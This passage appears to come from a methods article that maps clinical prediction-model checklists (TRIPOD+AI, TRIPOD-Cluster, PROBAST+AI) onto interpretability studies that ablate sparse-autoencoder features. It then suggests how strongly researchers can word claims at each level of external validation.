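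Existing checklists cover much of what a removal study should report. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model with any statistical or machine learning method. The table shows how the most relevant items apply to removal studies.

| TRIPOD+AI item | What a removal study should report |
| --- | --- |
| Sample size (10) | How precisely each setting can measure the gain, including where the cue misleads |
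| Variation between clusters (12d, 23b) | The gain in every setting and the prediction interval |
| Performance measures (12e) | Discrimination, calibration and net benefit for every comparison model |
| Model updating (12f, 24) | How each model was recalibrated, and its results afterwards |
| Thresholds (15) | The decision threshold and how the researchers chose it |
| Differences between datasets (16, 20c) | q, the outcome rate and the main characteristics of each setting |
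| Protocol, registration, data and code (18c–18f) | The dated plan and everything needed to repeat the test |
| Full model (22) | The weights, the SAE, the ablated latents and their replacement values |

The TRIPOD+AI checklist has no items on random ablations or input deletion, because an ordinary prediction model has no edit to test. A removal study could therefore satisfy every item without showing what caused the gain. The checklist also covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can comply fully. Some items, such as those on care pathways, have little relevance to a study of flattery in a language model, for example.

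TRIPOD-Cluster is 19-item guidance from Debray and colleagues on data from several sources. Its most useful requirement for removal studies is that researchers report how performance varies between sources, not just the pooled result.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study is sound. It has 18 questions about a model's evaluation and separates risk of bias from applicability, which removal studies often confuse. Risk of bias is the chance that the measured performance is systematically wrong for the target population. Applicability is whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the reader's intended use. An experiment on rebalanced X-rays can have a low risk of bias but apply poorly to a real hospital.

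*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes its analysis questions as covering sample size, validation strategy, missing data, leakage and overfitting. All of these also apply to validating a removal claim. For a language model, missing data would include questions it refused to answer.

### Is this too much for early research?

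Most interpretability teams can't organize a study at six hospitals, so requiring one would prevent a lot of useful work. Medical statisticians partly share this objection. Collins and colleagues say external validation at the development stage is an inefficient use of data, and nobody should do it just to satisfy editors or reviewers. If the development data are large and representative, and the internal validation is good, an immediate external test may not be needed.

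However, those arguments are about papers that introduce a model, where researchers can report its performance on the development population and leave other settings for later. A main result of better out-of-distribution behavior is already a claim about other settings, so researchers who postpone the external test should claim less.

Much of the protocol also takes little work. Freezing the edit takes no extra work, recalibration fits two numbers, and random ablations only require running the model again. Public data can supply a first external test, as it did for the chest X-ray models tested on five outside datasets. A reasonable early study would combine a constructed shift, these comparisons and one external dataset, and would report every dataset the researchers tried. Labeling new cases at many sites and paying for an independent test can wait until someone wants to rely on the edit.

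### What each level of evidence allows researchers to claim

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can definitively call a model externally valid. Even good, consistent results from tens of locations don't guarantee that the model will work at the next one, and populations may change over time. The same applies to an edit, so researchers should say where it helped and by how much instead of calling it "validated". The table suggests wording for each level of evidence, using invented figures. To say that removing the feature caused the gain, researchers also need comparisons with the recalibrated original and the random ablations at every level.

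| Evidence | Wording it permits | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validation | "On new cases from the same source, removal lowered accuracy by 1 point." | Whether removal helps when the correlation changes |
| Constructed shift | "When only the link between drains and disease was broken, removal raised accuracy by 20 points." | How strong that link is at real hospitals, and what else differs there |
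| One external setting | "At this hospital in 2025, removal raised accuracy by 5 points (95% interval 3 to 7)." | Whether the gain would be similar at other hospitals or in later years |
| Many external settings, prediction interval includes zero | "Removal helped on average in settings like these, but it may do harm in some." | Which new settings would benefit |
| Many external settings, prediction interval above zero | "Removal will probably help in a new setting of the same kind." | Whether it would help in other kinds of setting, or after conditions change |
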